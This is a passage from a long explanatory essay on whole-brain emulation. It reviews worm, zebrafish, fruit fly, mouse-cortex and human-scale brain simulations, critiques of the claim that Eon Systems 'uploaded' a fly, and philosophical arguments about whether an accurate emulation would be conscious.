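One of the most advanced models, BAAIWorm (2024), contains 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Each neuron is divided into many tiny compartments and has a selection from 14 kinds of ion channel, and the network drives a virtual body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags along a chemical trail much as a real one does. If the modellers delete the synapses, the network's activity breaks down and the worm moves forward poorly, so its movement depends partly on the wiring.

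The simulated worm only zigzags, while a real worm also sleeps, searches for food when it runs out, and learns which smells go with a meal. The modellers checked only five neurons against direct electrical recordings. They then adjusted the synapses until the whole network's activity resembled calcium recordings, and a different set of synapses might have fitted equally well.

No worm model includes neuropeptides, although the worm has more than 300 of them. This omission seems serious. When experimenters activated neurons in living worms and measured the effect on other neurons, across 23,433 pairs, the signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, and some travelled outside the synapses.

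Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the worms' biology. The best network could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to roughly two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation in the strict sense, not an emulation.

### The zebrafish larva

A young zebrafish larva is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of its brain. They have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva, about once a second for two hours, while it reacted to flashes and moving patterns. The fastest neurons are about a hundred times faster than that recording rate. A newer method can detect single spikes in roughly 30,000 neurons, but so far the data come from one fish.

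Each model covers a small part of what the animal does. simZFish reproduces how a fish swims to hold its place when the scene around it drifts. Its makers also put the network into a robot, which kept its position in moving water by sight alone. Each unit in the network stands for the average activity of a population of neurons, so the model is closer to a working diagram of a circuit than to a copy of a brain. Another model uses the actual wiring of about 3,000 brainstem neurons and correctly predicts how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position, but it has no body. Real larvae also hunt, sleep and learn to avoid places where they have received shocks, and neither model simulates any of this.

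The fish with 70,000 recorded neurons may be the most useful animal in the field. Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome to be ready about a year after their report, which would give modellers both the wiring and the activity of nearly a whole vertebrate brain from the same individual.

### The fruit fly model and its 91%

By September 2025, researchers had finished connectomes of a female fly's brain and a male fly's entire central nervous system. The male map has about 166,000 neurons, including 33,000 in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A map of a complete female nervous system was under way. Recording neural activity in flies is harder, because air-filled tubes run through the brain and scatter light.

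Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the female connectome into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Every one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with a second equation for the input from its synapses:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{rest})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the voltage of neuron *i* and *g* is the input reaching it. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells, rising if the upstream neuron is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage returns to rest more slowly, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses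 have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

The team tuned only one number, the 0.275, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. The other numbers came from the connectome, earlier work on flies, and software that predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

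In each experiment, a researcher makes some sensory neurons fire and sees which other neurons fire in response. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 responded in only one run out of 100. This is good evidence that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just the network's size.

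Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 model predictions they could check against real flies were right. These included whether a type of neuron responds to sugar, whether switching it on makes the fly extend its proboscis, and whether silencing it stops the fly from doing so. All of the predictions concerned taste, feeding or the cleaning of the antennae, so the figure does not measure how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces or what share of the model's neurons behave correctly.

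Many of the predictions were also easy to get right. In the largest experiment, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that only 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 did too. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but answering "no" for every type would have been right 87% of the time, because only 14 of the 106 caused movement. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%.

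For a model with one tuned number, 84% is still impressive. Some of the correct predictions were also new. One was that a poorly understood group of taste neurons, which researchers had linked to an attraction to salt, would suppress feeding. Experiments on live flies confirmed this.

The model fails to reproduce the effect of a type of neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by quieting another neuron that normally holds feeding back. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so Phantom has no activity to quiet. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, hunger and other internal states, direct electrical connections between cells, and the shapes of the neurons, and its synapses never change.

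The model comes close to Zanichelli and colleagues' minimal brain emulation in wiring and number of neurons, but it treats all neurons alike, while their standard requires diverse cell types. Even the strongest sugar signal activates only 455 of the 127,400 neurons, and none are active without a signal, so the model does not have a mind if a mind requires continuous activity across the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet run a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting rates.

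### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released videos of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It describes combining existing parts, chiefly Shiu's brain model and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and uses the activity of a handful of output neurons to move the body. Most of these output neurons are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body and number more than 1,000 in a real fly.

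| What the fly does | What the connectome model supplies | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | A signal for forward speed, from the neuron type oDN1 | A controller, trained to imitate real flies, that moves the legs |
| Turns | A signal from two types of descending neuron | A hand-set rule that converts the signal into turning |
| Cleans its antennae | A path from touch neurons to descending neurons | "Virtual dust" that sets off the touch neurons, and a controller for the movement |
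| Eats | A path from taste neurons to MN9 | A rule that treats MN9 activity as feeding |
| Sees | Very little that affects behaviour | A separate model of the visual system, whose output Eon calls somewhat "decorative" |

The connectome helps select what the simulated fly does, but it does not compute how to move the six legs. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord handles much of that, and Eon Systems' model does not include one. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to test a brain model's commands, but a poor basis for saying that the brain model produces the walking.

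Andregg's posts also cited "91% behavior accuracy". The Verge could not establish what this meant, and Eon's technical account does not mention it. The most likely source is the 91% from Shiu's paper, since the virtual fly uses that brain model. If so, the number describes a brain model that had no body and does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, publicly called the announcement misleading. Biologists have the fly's wiring and good predictions of its neurotransmitters, but they lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. Completing one could take years or decades.

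The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) gives three main reasons for rejecting the word "upload". First, the body could hide mistakes in the brain, because the body's controllers would turn even random signals into what looks like a fly walking. Second, Eon had not shown that the model's internal activity matches a living fly's, for example in the circuit that works as the fly's compass. Third, an upload should carry the memories of a particular animal, and this model is generic.

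An experiment soon supported the first objection. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combined system to walk, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. An artificial neural network learned to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. If a model of a worm's connectome can make a fly's body walk, walking is almost no evidence that a simulation contains a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network might work just as well. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" might be a better name.

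The objection does not apply to Shiu's original model, which failed when the team shuffled its connections. Eon could run the same test on the embodied fly. If the fly still found the food, cleaned itself and ate in the right order with its connections shuffled, the connectome would be contributing nothing to that behavior.

The model contains estimates of neurotransmitters, predicted by software, and of connection strengths, based on synapse counts, although nobody has measured most of them directly. Some critics overstated its gaps, including Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and told The Verge that the model lacked both.

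In the original thread on X, quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg wrote that "nobody" knows what the fly experiences, and that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously. Andregg went further in an interview with The Verge, saying that the group and its academic collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. That remark has since spread widely, and its original source is The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

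The reason is weak even for someone who believes that software can be conscious. Eon says that vision barely affects what the simulated fly does. "Tasting" means that the program raises the firing rate of neurons labelled as sugar sensors when the virtual leg touches virtual food. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, so the case for consciousness would have to rest on what happens between the sensors and the response, which Eon has not compared with a living fly. Andregg's earlier statement that nobody knows was better.

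### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had checked and corrected just over 1,700 of its axons.

Modellers have nevertheless built much bigger networks. In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), where two of the lead researchers work, called it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". The simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Its neurons are far more detailed than those in the fly model, with hundreds of compartments each. One second of activity takes up to 32 seconds to compute.

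The team built the model from databases of cell types and of the connections between regions, so "copy" is too strong a word. Nobody has a synapse-by-synapse map of a mouse's cortex. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model does not make it "complete or accurate". The model has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and its sensory input is crude. It also covers only the cortex, which contains about a seventh of the mouse's neurons. It therefore lacks the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes, the AI researcher quoted earlier, regards as the source of innate drives.

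Researchers have checked smaller models of mouse cortex more closely. An earlier Allen Institute model of visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its builders compared it with recordings from mice watching moving stripes, checking firing rates and which directions of movement each kind of neuron responded to most strongly. Some of its predictions about the wiring later proved correct. But when researchers later compared the flow of current through the layers of the cortex, the model did not match, and they had to change its connections. A model can evidently pass one test for the wrong reasons, which is a reason for caution about a much larger network that has passed fewer tests.

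The Fugaku model is still relevant to accidental minds because it shows that a laboratory can now run a network with the size and cellular detail of a mouse's cortex long before it has the data to make the network behave like one. People often expect researchers to achieve both at once.

### Human-scale runs

Human-scale models have even less data to draw on than smaller ones. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, containing roughly 16,000 cells. When the map was first released, people had fully corrected the reconstructions of only 104 of them. Recordings of single human neurons come mostly from patients having brain surgery or living with brain implants.

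The Digital Twin Brain, a simulation that runs on about 14,000 graphics chips, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. Its builders used brain scans to estimate how many neurons to put in each cube of tissue 3 mm across and how likely any two cubes were to be connected. An average cube holds around two million neurons. The scans cannot show which individual neurons connect to each other, so the program assigns those connections at random. Each simulated cortical neuron receives about 1,000 synapses on average, compared with about 10,000 for a real one.

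The team tuned the network to match functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Across the cortex, the simulated signals had a 0.75 correlation with the real ones. But each signal averages over a vast number of neurons, and countless different networks could produce the same average. A person's memories and skills probably depend on the details that this averaging removes.

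A 2021 simulation of the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has a similar weakness. It had 68 billion neurons and reproduced a reflex that steadies the eyes. One important type of cell fired 50 to 80 times a second during the simulated reflex. Animal studies had found rates from 20 to 100, so a wide range of models would have matched them.

These projects mainly test whether a computer has enough memory to hold the network and can pass signals between its chips quickly enough. A network with the wrong connections serves that purpose nearly as well as one with the right ones, so a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain is no reason to think a human mind is close. It does mean computing power may not hold the field back for long once the data exist. Arkhipov thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, could already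 fit on Fugaku.

### How soon could this change?

Eon hopes to emulate a complete mouse brain by about 2028. This is very unlikely, because even mapping the brain would probably take longer. One current project plans to spend five years imaging up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, roughly 2% of the total, with two advanced electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published soon after Eon's announcement, much of the fly research community thought that uploading even a fly was probably decades away.

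The cost of reconstructing connectomes is falling quickly, however. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, so the price has to fall much further before anyone maps a human brain. Imaging a human brain within a decade would also take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds.

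Progress in recording is slower. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years. At that pace, going from today's one million to every neuron in a mouse would take about 30 years. Optical methods have recently sped up progress, but the physics of light in brain tissue may stop the trend well before then. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that modellers of mammals will have to use rules learned in fish and flies to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

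Artificial intelligence could make many of these steps happen earlier than forecast, though it will speed up some more than others. It has already transformed how neurons are traced. In 2018 a person needed about 11 hours to reconstruct one fly neuron, and a few years later better software had cut the human work to 19 minutes. Newer programs make far fewer mistakes, so forecasts that assume large numbers of human proofreaders are probably out of date. AI might also discover the rules that link a neuron's structure to its behaviour, which would speed up emulation more than anything else. But it would need to learn from the right measurements, which people still have to make in living tissue, through experiments that can't be rushed. With such help, human emulation could come sooner than the 2026 memo's mid-2040s, though how much sooner depends on how far good inference can replace slow experiments.

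If mapping speeds up more than physiology, the first complete mouse models will have accurate wiring but many guessed parameters. Laboratories might then run them for years without knowing how closely they resemble a mouse.

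## Would a running emulation be conscious?

Suppose researchers overcome these obstacles and run an accurate emulation of a human brain on an ordinary supercomputer. It remembers its childhood, complains of headaches and insists it is conscious. Some philosophers and neuroscientists would believe it. Others would say it experiences nothing, or that the answer depends on the computer's chips or on whether the emulation has a body. They could agree about everything the emulation does and still disagree about whether it is conscious, because they have different views about what in a brain produces experience.

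### Computational functionalism

Functionalists believe that consciousness depends on what a system does, including how its internal parts affect one another, rather than on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant activity is computation, so a digital computer running the right program would be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues against this view but acknowledges that many people accept it, openly or as an unstated assumption.

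Chalmers (1995) makes one of the best-known arguments on the functionalist side in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He describes a system's functional organisation by the number of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. The description leaves out what the parts are made of. Under his "principle of organizational invariance", if a brain with a certain fine-grained organisation is conscious, anything else with that organisation, in the corresponding state, has exactly the same experiences. He means this as a law of nature, so he can accept that zombies are imaginable while denying that the real world could contain one with a human's organisation.

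An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense has the brain's organisation at a chosen level of detail. If Chalmers is right, and that level is fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, the emulation has whatever experiences the brain would have had. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers begins by supposing that the principle is false. A robot with silicon chips in place of neurons could then have exactly the same organisation as a human being but no experience.

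In this thought experiment, a surgeon gradually turns the human into the robot. The surgeon first replaces one neuron with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and gives the same outputs. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the chemistry between them is no longer necessary. This continues until no neurons remain. Because each replacement preserves the system's organisation, the person's behaviour stays the same throughout.

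Experience has to disappear at some point in the series. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers considers this very unlikely, since no known fundamental law of nature has such a jump.

The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the series, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise, but he hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the robot at the end of the series is conscious too.

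In 1992 John Searle, a philosopher who rejects functionalism, described the halfway patient differently. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the patient's brain could account for this panic. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle would hardly want to attribute the panic to the chips. Chalmers's reply seems right, unless thoughts can change without any change in how the brain works.

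The fading argument does not rule out a silicon copy with different experiences, such as seeing blue where the human sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility. If the human and the copy differ this much, somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon builds the silicon version of that tenth, installs it next to the person's own tissue and adds a switch. Each time somebody flips the switch, the apple on the desk changes from red to blue, or back, in the person's experience. But the person's organisation is the same in both positions, so the person notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.

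Chalmers thinks these "dancing qualia" are even less believable than Joe. He adds that the molecules in an ordinary brain are always changing while its organisation stays much the same, so if the material made a difference, everyone's experiences might already be changing without their noticing. The argument leaves a few gaps, including that very slight differences in shade could escape notice and that the surgeon cannot swap parts directly between systems that run at different speeds. The second gap might matter for emulations, since large ones may run slower than real brains, as the mouse cortex on Fugaku does. Chalmers replies that the surgeon could use a version running at normal speed, and that it would be odd if speed alone could change what an experience is like.

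### Weaknesses in the replacement argument

Chalmers presents all this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Seth cites Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, the patient's experience would change as the surgery went on, and the patient might not notice, because people don't always experience a change in their experience. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima say that the dancing argument equivocates.

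Performing the surgery would not settle the matter. Chalmers expects to report a constant red throughout and become more convinced than ever. But he would make the same report if his experiences were dancing, because his organisation determines what he reports. Someone who distrusts the robot's reports has no obvious reason to trust Joe's, which come from the same organisation.

So the argument rests on how strange it would be for rational people to be so badly mistaken about their own experience. This is a real problem for Chalmers's opponents. They can reduce it by pointing out that human introspection developed in brains made of neurons, and that nobody knows how reliable it would be in a brain that was half silicon.

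Another objection is that the surgery might be impossible. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. Some neurons may also fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging molecules. Seth draws on work by the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao to argue that silicon parts would inevitably behave differently from living ones. If behaviour changes during the surgery, it is not puzzling that experience might change too.

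Chalmers answers that the principle covers only systems that really have the same organisation. This protects the principle but makes it less useful. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar cells to have the necessary organisation.

A software emulation does not face quite the same difficulty, because it simulates the nitric oxide as well as the neurons, and a programmer can give every part of a neuron access to its concentration. That takes more computing power but no impossible sensors. Whether brains have the scale separation that emulation needs is also partly an empirical question, and Seth describes new measures that could help researchers test for it.

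The step from chips to software is harder to justify, because in the surgery every neuron has its own chip, while an ordinary computer stores numbers representing the neurons and its processors update them in turn. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. He replaces the neurons with tiny people following instructions, then has them take over one another's tasks and keep written records, until one person does all the work. He says that if the marks on paper still have the right causal organisation, the whole system has experiences, although the person doing the paperwork does not share them.

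This is close to a processor updating a brain model in memory, and it is the least intuitive part of the argument. Derek Shiller, another philosopher Seth discusses, worries that functionalists who are too relaxed about what counts as a part will find a brain's organisation in a bucket of water. He suggests that a real part must play its role through its own causal powers. A simulated neuron might not qualify, because it is a set of numbers that does nothing until a processor reads it. Functionalists can reply that stored numbers do have effects, because changing one changes what the processor does next.

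### From the argument to moral concern

In *Ethical Aspects of Computational Neuroscience*, Bancroft (2013) applied the fading qualia argument to brain simulations. Bancroft concluded that if a sufficiently detailed simulation could be operationally equivalent to an organic brain, then "we must consider extending protections against suffering to simulations".

This is a reasonable inference, but it depends on what counts as "sufficiently detailed". Chalmers starts with a conscious brain and keeps its organisation intact at every step, so his argument does not cover a model that leaves out much of that organisation. It therefore does not support the claim that Shiu and colleagues' fly model is conscious, though it does not show that the model is unconscious either.

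In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious", but they do not say how high the fidelity has to be. They offer the claim tentatively and cite Chalmers for part of the argument. They also think that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and that the speed of the computation determines how fast time passes for the emulated mind. If they are right, repeating a painful experiment on a thousand copies of an emulation would cause a thousand times as much pain as running it on one.

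### Searle and the simulated storm

Searle's main objection is that simulating a process need not produce it. He used "simulation" loosely to mean any computer model, so his objection applies to emulations too.

Searle's best-known illustration is the Chinese room, retold in Elamrani's *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025). A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The answers make sense to a Chinese speaker outside, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also follows instructions for handling symbols, does not understand anything either. He accepts that computer models of the mind are useful for testing hypotheses, but denies that such a model is itself a mind.

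A model of a brain might not experience anything, however accurate it is. Seth notes that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer," and a model of digestion likewise doesn't digest food.

One reply in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* is that a simulated calculator really does add, even though simulated water isn't wet. Likewise, somebody playing a game on an emulated Atari is really playing it. Seth agrees that simulating a computation produces that computation, so the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or rain. The storm example can't settle this because it assumes that consciousness is like rain. Functionalists sometimes answer that a simulated person in the storm would feel wet, but Seth correctly objects that this assumes consciousness is like arithmetic.

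The Chinese room has a similar weakness. The person inside understands no Chinese, but the whole system still might, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language although no single neuron in their brain does. Searle's example makes it feel absurd that a set of instructions could understand anything, and Block produced a similar feeling by imagining the population of China passing signals like neurons. Chalmers replies that it seems equally absurd that a mass of neurons should be conscious, "and yet it happens". His reply does not show that the room understands Chinese, but it does show that the feeling of absurdity is weak evidence against it.

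### Does consciousness depend on life?

Searle left it rather unclear what brains have that computers lack. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers, Seth (2026) answers that brains are alive, and argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. The academic paper makes the case at greater length. Seth calls this position biological naturalism and defines it as the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

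On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong, and what a person consciously sees is the brain's best guess about what is there. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, more to keep the body's condition within safe limits than to find out what that condition is. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, while the sight of a chair mostly doesn't.

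Seth also argues that this work of staying alive extends to individual cells. Each cell, including each neuron, continually rebuilds its own material and maintains its own boundary, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Computers don't do this. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware so that the same program will run on any suitable machine. Seth says there may be no such separation between what a brain does and what it is.

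Seth links metabolism and perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that living things persist by minimising a quantity that, under certain assumptions, amounts to prediction error. If the principle holds, the two may in some physical sense be the same process. Seth notes that researchers still dispute the principle's larger claims.

On Seth's view, even a perfect digital emulation of a human brain would not be conscious. Adding simulated metabolism would not help, because nothing in the computer would actually be keeping itself alive. A conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, although Seth doesn't insist that it be made of carbon.

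The early steps of this argument are more convincing than the last. Human experience may well take the form it does because brains evolved to keep bodies alive. But an emulated brain would make the same predictions about heartbeat, hunger and pain, so if those predictions are enough to produce feeling, the emulation would feel too. Seth also has to show that they produce feeling only in something that is really at risk of dying, and there is much less evidence for that. Seth's examples of neurons whose firing depends on their metabolism show that a good model may need equations for metabolism, but they don't show that a system built from equations can't be conscious.

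Kleiner also objects, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them without being alive, life itself would not be what matters for consciousness.

Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive, and concludes that biological naturalism is no more speculative than computational functionalism. That is fair, but every known conscious system also has neurons and an evolutionary history, so this doesn't show that life is the important feature. Seth admits that the case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

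Some views fall between Seth's and the functionalists'. Consciousness might be a computation that only certain materials can carry out, or it might depend on things a digital computer can only approximate, such as continuous electric fields. Seth takes seriously the argument that whatever brains compute probably depends on their particular material, because keeping software independent of hardware takes constant error correction, which uses a lot of energy, and brains run on very little power. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher, calls computation that is tied to its hardware in this way "mortal computation" because it dies with the hardware. Even if brains work this way, a digital computer might reproduce the important features of the computation by using more energy.

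### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies a conscious experience with a physical system's cause-effect structure, meaning the full pattern of how its parts constrain one another's past and future states. Φ measures how much of that structure would be lost if the system were split into separate parts. The theory implies that consciousness exists wherever Φ reaches a maximum.

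According to IIT, a network in which signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero. A network with the right feedback has some consciousness, whether or not it is made of living cells, but the feedback must exist physically between real components.

An ordinary computer running a brain emulation doesn't have the brain's feedback in this sense. Simulated neuron A may affect simulated neuron B and receive signals back, but the computer's transistors are physically connected in the same way whether it is running a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay et al., 2024) compares a small network of simple on-off units with a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. Although the two do the same thing, IIT's calculations give them different cause-effect structures and so different experiences, if any.

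According to integrated information theory (IIT), an emulation could become conscious when moved to a neuromorphic chip, whose hardware is modelled on a nervous system, even if its behaviour and its description as a program stayed the same. If the chip had a separate circuit for each neuron and physical connections between the circuits, its causal structure could resemble the brain's. A chip that used each circuit to simulate many neurons in turn might not be enough.

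Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT because they think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people believe they are conscious and talk about it. An emulation on an ordinary computer would say the same things about its experiences as the original person, apparently for the same reasons, yet IIT implies that it would have few or no experiences. IIT also has trouble with the dancing qualia thought experiment, in which a switch transfers part of someone's brain activity to an ordinary computer. IIT implies that the person's experience might then change drastically without the person being able to notice.

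Defenders of IIT can reply that a person's talk about experience comes from the conscious structure, while the computer produces the same words through a different physical process. This reply is coherent, but it means accepting the gap between experience and judgment that Chalmers finds implausible. It also leaves the theory hard to test, since nobody can calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain.

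### Minds that need bodies

Some theorists hold that consciousness requires a body acting in an environment. If they are right, an emulated cortex with no senses or muscles is unlikely to be conscious, however many neurons it has. According to the Ethics Blog, the philosopher Kathinka Evers and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai ask whether anyone could simulate a whole human brain even in principle, given that real brains are embedded in bodies.

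People have vivid experiences in dreams while lying almost still and taking in little from outside. This shows that a brain can be conscious for a while without movement, but not that it could be conscious without a body, because a dreamer has a living body and years of practice in using it. Clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish might be a better test, because they are alive but typically have no body. However, there is no accepted way yet to tell whether they are conscious.

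The simplest reply, from Mandelbaum, is to give the emulation a body of some kind. Seth says a virtual body should be enough if computation is sufficient for consciousness. If consciousness depends on the physical material, a virtual body may not help, just as simulated rain doesn't make anything wet. A robot that had to find energy and avoid damage would have real needs to regulate, though it would not build and rebuild itself as a cell does.

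### Emulations and language models

The table assumes that the emulation is accurate and has a suitable virtual body.

| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Same emulation on chips with a circuit for each neuron | Language model on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious only if it happens to perform the right computation |
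| Biological naturalism | Not conscious | Not conscious, unless the hardware is in some sense alive | Not conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Little or no consciousness | Possibly conscious | Little or no consciousness |
| Views that require a body | Conscious if a virtual body counts | The same | Unlikely, unless acting through software counts |

Computational functionalists have the strongest reason to think that emulation is a more likely route to consciousness than language models. They don't know which computation matters. It might be the sharing of information across the whole brain, as global workspace theory proposes, or the brain's monitoring of its own states, as higher-order theories propose. An accurate emulation would include the right computation, whichever it is, because it would include everything the brain computes, whereas a language model would need to have acquired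 it in training. Chalmers's series also leads from a human brain to an emulation in small steps, and no similar series leads to a language model.

People who think consciousness requires a body will probably see an emulation as a stronger candidate than a chatbot, since it includes circuits for controlling a body. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. But a digital emulation is brain-like only in its software, so his strongest arguments count against it almost as much as against a chatbot. According to integrated information theory (IIT), the emulation has no advantage over a chatbot if both run on the same computer.

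The emulations being compared with language models do not exist yet. Bostrom and Shulman think some AI systems very unlike brains could be conscious, and that it is "not obvious" whether present ones are. A functionalist could reasonably consider a large language model a better candidate for consciousness today than a fly model whose neurons fire only when stimulated.

### What specialists believe

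According to Elamrani, leading researchers at a 2001 workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory broadly agreed that computers or robots could in principle be conscious one day. Later surveys found less agreement.

For *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state of consciousness science*, Francken and colleagues (2022) collected answers from 166 people who attended the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in 2018 or 2019. About two thirds thought machines such as robots definitely or probably could be conscious, now or in the future. The sample was small and included students, and people who choose to attend such meetings may not be typical.

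Philosophers were more doubtful. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 of them for *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), though not all answered every question. When asked which groups have "some members" that are conscious, about 39% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and about 3% included the systems of the time.

Neither question was about brain emulation, and someone could doubt that chatbots will ever be conscious but expect a copied brain to be. The philosophers' survey did ask what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital emulation. About 27% chose survival and 54% chose death. But this question was about personal identity, so someone could answer "death" and still believe that the emulation would be conscious, as a new person.

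### What the disagreement does to a threshold

Functionalists would place the threshold of mind somewhere on a scale of detail and accuracy, so for them Zanichelli and colleagues' seven dimensions are at least the right kind of thing to measure. Proponents of IIT think that having a mind depends on the physical circuits rather than the program. If Seth is right, a digital emulation could keep improving on all seven dimensions without getting any closer to having a mind. No single neuron count or fidelity score could therefore mark the threshold under all three views.

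A threshold for precautions can take account of several views at once. The chance that an emulation is conscious is the chance that each view is true, multiplied by the chance that the emulation is conscious if it is, added up over all the views:

$$P(\text{conscious}) = \sum_i P(V_i)\,P(\text{conscious} \mid V_i)$$

A researcher might be 95% sure that only living things can be conscious and give the other 5% to computational functionalism. If they also think there is a 50% chance that a mouse emulation has captured the right computation, their estimate of the chance that it is conscious is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. That is slightly higher than the 2% chance that, in the earlier example, might already warrant precautions for a mouse emulation. So even someone nearly certain that Seth is right may need to take precautions.

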